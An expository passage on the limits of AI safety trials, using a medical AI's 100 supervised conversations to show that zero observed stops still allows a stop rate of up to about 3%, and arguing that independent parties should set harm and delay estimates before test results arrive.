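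Before each step, the company should work out what a good result would allow it to conclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this case by comparing AI testing with early drug approvals, when regulators accepted a lack of visible harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. In AMIE's case, supervising doctors watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with doctors needing to stop up to about 3% of conversations, or 30,000 in a million. It justifies a larger supervised trial but not an unsupervised release.

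A delay costs the company money, while patients suffer most of the harm from a bad release, so the company may be tempted to overestimate *D* and underestimate *H*. Someone with no stake in the release date should set both figures before the test results arrive.
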